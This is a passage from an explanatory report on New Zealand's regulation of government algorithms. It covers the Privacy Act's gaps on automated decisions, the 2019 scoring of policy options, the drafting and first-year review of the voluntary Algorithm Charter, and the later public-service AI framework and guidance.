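Parliament did not adopt the proposal, and the Privacy Act 2020 contains no specific rule on automated decisions. The committee examining the bill had reported in March 2019 without recommending it. *Playing a short game on the privacy bill* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Chapman Tripp, listed transparency for algorithmic decisions among the changes Edwards had sought without success. Justice officials had indicated that further reform along these lines might be needed for the European Union to keep recognising New Zealand's privacy law as adequate. That recognition makes it easier for businesses to receive personal data from Europe.

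MacPherson herself later argued for one as Deputy Privacy Commissioner, when she signed the Privacy Commissioner's (2025) submission to Parliament on a bill to expand automated decisions about benefits. The submission repeated the office's recommendation that the Privacy Act include specific protections. It also cited Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts and wrongly issued them on a huge scale.

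Benefit law already had a narrower safeguard. Section 363A of the Social Security Act allows the Ministry of Social Development to automate some decisions only if it has an approved standard that it reviews at least every three years. MacPherson wanted the ministry to complete that review before its wider powers began in July 2025. To her knowledge, the ministry had not fully reviewed the standard since developing it in 2021.

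Michael Webster, the current Privacy Commissioner, continued the campaign in *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5*, a statement marking the anniversary in December 2025. He said people should know why an automated decision goes against them. Parliament has amended the Act, but to close a different gap that the European Union had identified. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Enhancing the Privacy Act*, the main change, in force since 1 May 2026, concerns personal information that agencies collect from someone other than the person it is about.

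New Zealand's Privacy Act therefore still imposes no strict duty to disclose automated decision-making, as the law firm Buddle Findlay explains in *AI In The Machine*. In Australia, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy law will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make using personal information. The duty also applies to programs that play a substantial and direct part in a decision made by a person, so it could cover some systems that Article 22, read literally, would miss.

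## From the Principles to the Algorithm Charter and later rules

The 2018 assessment made recommendations that agencies were free to ignore. On 31 October 2018, six days after Stats NZ published the assessment, ministers asked the Government Chief Data Steward and the Government Chief Digital Officer to propose a formal response. This eventually led to the Algorithm Charter, which agencies sign voluntarily and apply according to their own estimate of risk.

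### The choice in 2019

By June 2019 officials had four options, which they set out for ministers in *Commissioning the work*, a briefing on the government's data website, data.govt.nz. Agencies could each keep responding to the recommendations in their own way. Ministers could impose an action plan with a specific step for each recommendation. Agencies could sign a voluntary charter. Or the government could build its data analysts' skills through training, a code of ethics and eventually a professional body.

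Officials scored each option from 0 ("none") to 3 ("significant") on four criteria:

| Option | Fit with the assessment's recommendations | Immediate resource implications | Fit with data priorities | Foundational to the data system | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandated action plan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Voluntary charter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
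| Capacity building | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Officials recommended the charter and capacity building together, although the mandated plan had scored higher than the charter. They explained that agencies had "limited appetite" for the mandate but broadly supported the other two options. Agencies had said that existing arrangements were good enough, that they had few staff to spare and that they did not want a response that stifled innovation.

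The scoring looks faulty because the totals seem to favour options for needing more resources. The mandated plan got the top mark for resource implications, though officials described it elsewhere in the briefing as needing a lot of resources. The status quo needed none and got 0. Reversing the resource scores gives the charter and capacity building 9 each, the mandated plan 7 and the status quo 3, which would have supported the recommendation. Officials instead relied on the preferences of agencies, which had an obvious interest in avoiding a mandate.

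Two reports published in May 2019 called for regulators, one for government use of AI and the other for social media companies. Officials supported a regulator in principle but first wanted to improve existing arrangements and gather experience and evidence on which to base any regulation. That sequence is reasonable if someone collects the evidence, but officials warned in the same briefing that progress under a charter would be difficult to monitor. Ministers endorsed the recommendation in June and agreed that the work could eventually lead to regulation of both public and private algorithms.

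The assessment had also recommended that agencies be able to get independent advice, so on 30 July 2019 MacPherson formed the Data Ethics Advisory Group to advise them on new uses of data. "We need to be honest and acknowledge that we don't have all the answers," she said in Scoop's *Stats NZ convenes Data Ethics Advisory Group* (2019). Juliet Gerrard, the Prime Minister's chief science adviser, chaired the group, which was to meet four times a year. Its first members included a law professor, a university ethics manager and the chief executive of Women's Refuge.

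### Drafting the Charter

The Charter's first draft repeated several of the Principles but gave little detail on how to carry them out. Officials consulted 28 agencies, and 17 replied in writing. Some were ready to sign, while others wanted to know what the Charter would cover and how it would be enforced. *Developing the Charter*, a September 2019 briefing on data.govt.nz, reports that much of the feedback considered the Charter "too little", but that agencies had also opposed the mandated plan as "too much".

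The next draft committed signatories to use the Principles in their work over the following five years. It also listed ten actions, such as offering technical information about algorithms on request and explaining how people could appeal an automated decision to a human. The version released for public consultation on 17 October 2019 covered only operational algorithms.

The consultation drew 34 submissions. Most submitters supported a charter, but many saw no reason to limit it to operational algorithms. Officials therefore proposed in February 2020 that the Charter cover every new algorithm from the date an agency signed. Agencies would have five years to make existing algorithms comply with both the Charter and the Principles.

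Some agencies, including heavy users of data, said they would not sign on those terms. In data.govt.nz's *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020), officials estimated that a charter limited to operational algorithms would cover one to six per agency. They did not know how many the wider version would cover. Agencies broadly supported a compromise that would have started with operational algorithms and expanded after two years to everything except business rules.

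After a delay caused by the COVID-19 lockdown, government officials stopped trying to define which algorithms counted and instead added a risk matrix. Under data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), an agency rates how likely an algorithm is to cause unintended harm (improbable, occasional or probable) and how great the impact would be (low, moderate or high). The agency "could" apply the Charter if the combined rating is low, "should" apply it if the rating is moderate, and "must" apply it if the rating is high.

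An advantage of this approach is that Immigration New Zealand could not have avoided the Charter by describing its overstayer ranking as just a spreadsheet. But the impact categories are loosely defined. Impact is low if it is isolated "and/or" not serious, and high if it is widespread "and/or" serious. A passport check that briefly delayed thousands of people would fit both definitions, and the agency would decide which one applied.

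Officials expected critics to object that agencies would be assessing themselves. They replied, in data.govt.nz's *Finalising the work*, that agencies had the public's best interests in mind and knew the most about the risks. That knowledge is a good reason for an agency to make the first assessment, but it doesn't explain why nobody else should check it. Officials did promise a review after a year.

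The final text dropped the five-year promise. It lists the Principles under "Foundations" with five other items, including an international agreement on open government and an industry forum's AI principles. Bushell-Embling (2020), in *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*, reported that 21 agencies had signed at the launch in late July.

### What happened to each principle

The Charter has six commitments, but they do not match the six Principles one for one:

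| Principle in 2018 | Equivalent in the 2020 Charter | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Clear public benefit | Partnership: deliver public benefit "through Treaty commitments" by embedding a te ao Māori perspective | No separate duty to demonstrate a benefit |
| Data fit for purpose | Data: understand its limitations, and identify and manage bias | Less detail on how staff collected the data and on its reuse |
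| Focus on people | People: engage with interested groups and consult those affected | Consultation replaces rules on protecting and keeping personal information |
| Transparency | Transparency: explain how algorithms inform decisions | Plain-English documentation and details of the data become examples of what an agency "may" provide |
| Understanding limitations | No separate commitment | Limitations and bias move under data |
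| Human oversight | Human oversight: name a contact, provide a way to challenge decisions and explain the role of humans | No demand for human judgement in significant decisions |
| No separate principle | Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences | New commitment |

The Charter is firmer than the Principles in some ways. An agency's chief executive, chief privacy officer and senior manager responsible for algorithms all sign it, so named officials make the commitment. Its commitment to regular peer review is also more specific than the general instruction in the Principles to check for bias.

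The Charter is weaker than the Principles on public benefit. Under the Principles, the Ministry of Social Development should be able to show that its school-leaver model does some good, whereas it could meet the Charter's equivalent commitment by building a Māori perspective into a model that helps nobody. The Treaty wording responded to a genuine complaint, since half of the public submissions supported including te ao Māori but called for the Charter to go further and be clearer about what that meant. Officials could have added this wording and kept the more general test of public benefit.

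The provision on oversight changed even more. Inland Revenue's automatic deductions could satisfy the Charter's version even if no official was involved in the original decision, as long as the department explained this, named a contact and offered a review.

### Who holds agencies to account

Several submitters wanted an independent body to monitor the Charter. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, went further and called for regulation that gave people redress and gave Māori a role in governing the data. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* called the wording "weak and vague" and argued that a voluntary charter could not protect Māori rights and interests. It also objected that agencies were to check for bias "periodically", because the draft did not define the term or state any consequence if they found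 bias.

Officials answered in the February 2020 briefing, also published as data.govt.nz's *Developing the Charter*. Chief executives are responsible for their agencies' decisions and answer to the State Services Commissioner. People can complain to the Ombudsman about how an agency has behaved, or to the Privacy Commissioner about their personal information. Since algorithms mostly supported existing services, officials saw no need for a new organisation, but they added the contact point and the channel for challenging decisions.

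Someone refused a benefit could already complain, whether or not the agency had used software, but a complaint system works badly for people who don't know that an algorithm affected them, and it is not designed to detect a small bias spread over thousands of cases. In 2025 MacPherson, by then deputy privacy commissioner, told Parliament that the Privacy Commissioner's office did not think its own law was adequate either.

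In February 2020, officials also suggested that the Data Steward could publish a quarterly list of signatories' new algorithms, which would have met part of the criticism. The final Charter does not mention such a list.

### The first-year review

Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to carry out the promised review, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). Two consultants interviewed ten outside experts and the 14 agencies they considered most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also sent questionnaires to other agencies, including some that had not signed the Charter, and read agencies' policies and overseas frameworks. Stats NZ excluded the Charter's wording, its voluntary status and any evaluation of outcomes from the review's scope. The review is therefore good evidence of what agencies found difficult, but not of whether the Charter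 made any decision fairer.

Support for the Charter was almost universal. Most of the progress in the first year was in listing algorithms and rating their risk. The Ministry of Justice published its list with the ratings, and the Police published a stocktake. Few agencies had applied the commitments to particular algorithms.

No agency said the Charter had stifled innovation, the fear that had led officials to narrow it. The consultants attributed this partly to how little agencies had done so far. One sophisticated user of algorithms had not signed because it feared the workload, which the consultants thought it might have overestimated.

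Most agencies found the risk matrix too simple to be of much use, and some used their own tools instead. Some worried that self-assessment made the matrix easy to "game". After agencies shared case studies, some thought another agency had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm. This is only an opinion, but the government had relied on these officials' judgement when it chose self-assessment.

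Many agencies did not know what would count as compliance. Some lacked the expertise to measure bias, and most were unsure how to put the Treaty commitment into practice. The few experts on Māori data were repeatedly asked to help, often without pay. Outside experts warned that people supervising software can become complacent, and that New Zealanders had very little opportunity to challenge a decision informed by an algorithm.

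The consultants suggested a public register of algorithms, a forum where agencies could share examples, and an oversight body. They rated the oversight body 4 out of 5 for importance but only 1 out of 5 for ease. Some of the experts also proposed non-binding audits, like those Archives New Zealand carries out on public records.

Nine months later, the government had no action plan for following up the findings, according to RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022). In December 2023, Stats NZ released a toolkit that helps agencies decide whether an algorithm needs a full impact assessment and, if so, carry one out.

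In *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington later sorted the other suggestions into seven groups and traced what happened to each. The government had completed two, the impact assessment tools and the forum. Two more had advanced, mainly through work outside the agencies in charge of the Charter. The researchers found no public evidence of progress on the other three, which included the register and the oversight body.

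*The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* reports that no agency had published an impact assessment in the toolkit's first two years. The chapter's December 2025 search of every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" found only one agency-wide stocktake, from the Ministry of Justice. A search like this can miss documents, but a member of the public probably wouldn't find more.

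Canada's government chose something closer to the mandated plan. Its directive on automated decisions requires agencies to publish their impact assessments, and specifies which levels of impact need peer review and who is qualified to do it. It also allows lower-impact systems to operate without direct human involvement. The Canadian government has reviewed the directive four times. New Zealand's Charter goes further on consulting communities and including indigenous perspectives, but the Canadian rules give officials clearer instructions.

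### Separate rules for AI

By mid-2026 data.govt.nz listed 29 signatories to the Charter, including every agency in the 2018 assessment except Customs. The page still named the Principles as one of the Charter's foundations.

For AI, however, officials now start from principles set by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rather than from the 2018 Principles. In February 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer launched an AI framework for the public service, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government forges path to responsible AI with new framework* (2025). The five OECD principles in digital.govt.nz's *Public Service AI Framework* cover inclusive and sustainable development, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The framework is not binding, and Cabinet has chosen "light-touch" regulation that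 relies on existing law rather than a separate AI act.

The framework has taken over much of the Principles' role without formally replacing them. digital.govt.nz's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), which covers generative AI, tells officials that the framework should underpin all their AI work. It also refers them to the Charter for help understanding high-risk algorithms, and to the impact assessment toolkit. The linked Charter page lists the 2018 Principles.

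The guidance restores some of what the Charter left out. It tells agencies to involve a human whenever they use generative AI to make decisions, and strongly recommends that they publish an up-to-date register of their generative AI use. It also says agencies should develop and share their own policies on generative AI. But these are recommendations, and they do not cover older predictive models such as the one for school leavers. In another chapter, *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, Bocacao and his co-authors argue that the guidance makes too little use of good practice from the Charter.

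One of the Charter's signatories has already gone against the advice on policies. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which includes Immigration New Zealand, began work on an AI policy in 2025 after its internal AI council asked for one. Staff and their union made almost 90 submissions, raising concerns about risk assessment, training and the lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori. The ministry dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling staff. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that the ministry wanted to "normalise" the use of AI and manage it through its existing technology oversight.

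That could work if the existing oversight were strong, since a separate policy doesn't guarantee good practice. But a trial the same month suggested that human review needs more attention. Seven people used Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. The drafts contained invented material, and most staff accepted the first version or made only minor edits when reviewing them. The trial's assessors warned that this increased the risk of errors, yet they described the human review as "robust" and recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within two years. MBIE said the recommendations were not its own and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun using the same kind of letters to test AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task with less supervision.

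The pressure to automate is growing. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced plans to cut about 8,700 public sector jobs, and RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) describes much heavier use of AI as central to the plan. If agencies cut the staff who check the software's work, they will find it harder to provide the human oversight that the guidance calls for.

The Government Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central register of AI by 2027, nine years after MacPherson told ministers that the government had no central record of its algorithms. During the 2026 election campaign, Labour promised to set up an AI office and give the public service "clear expectations", according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).
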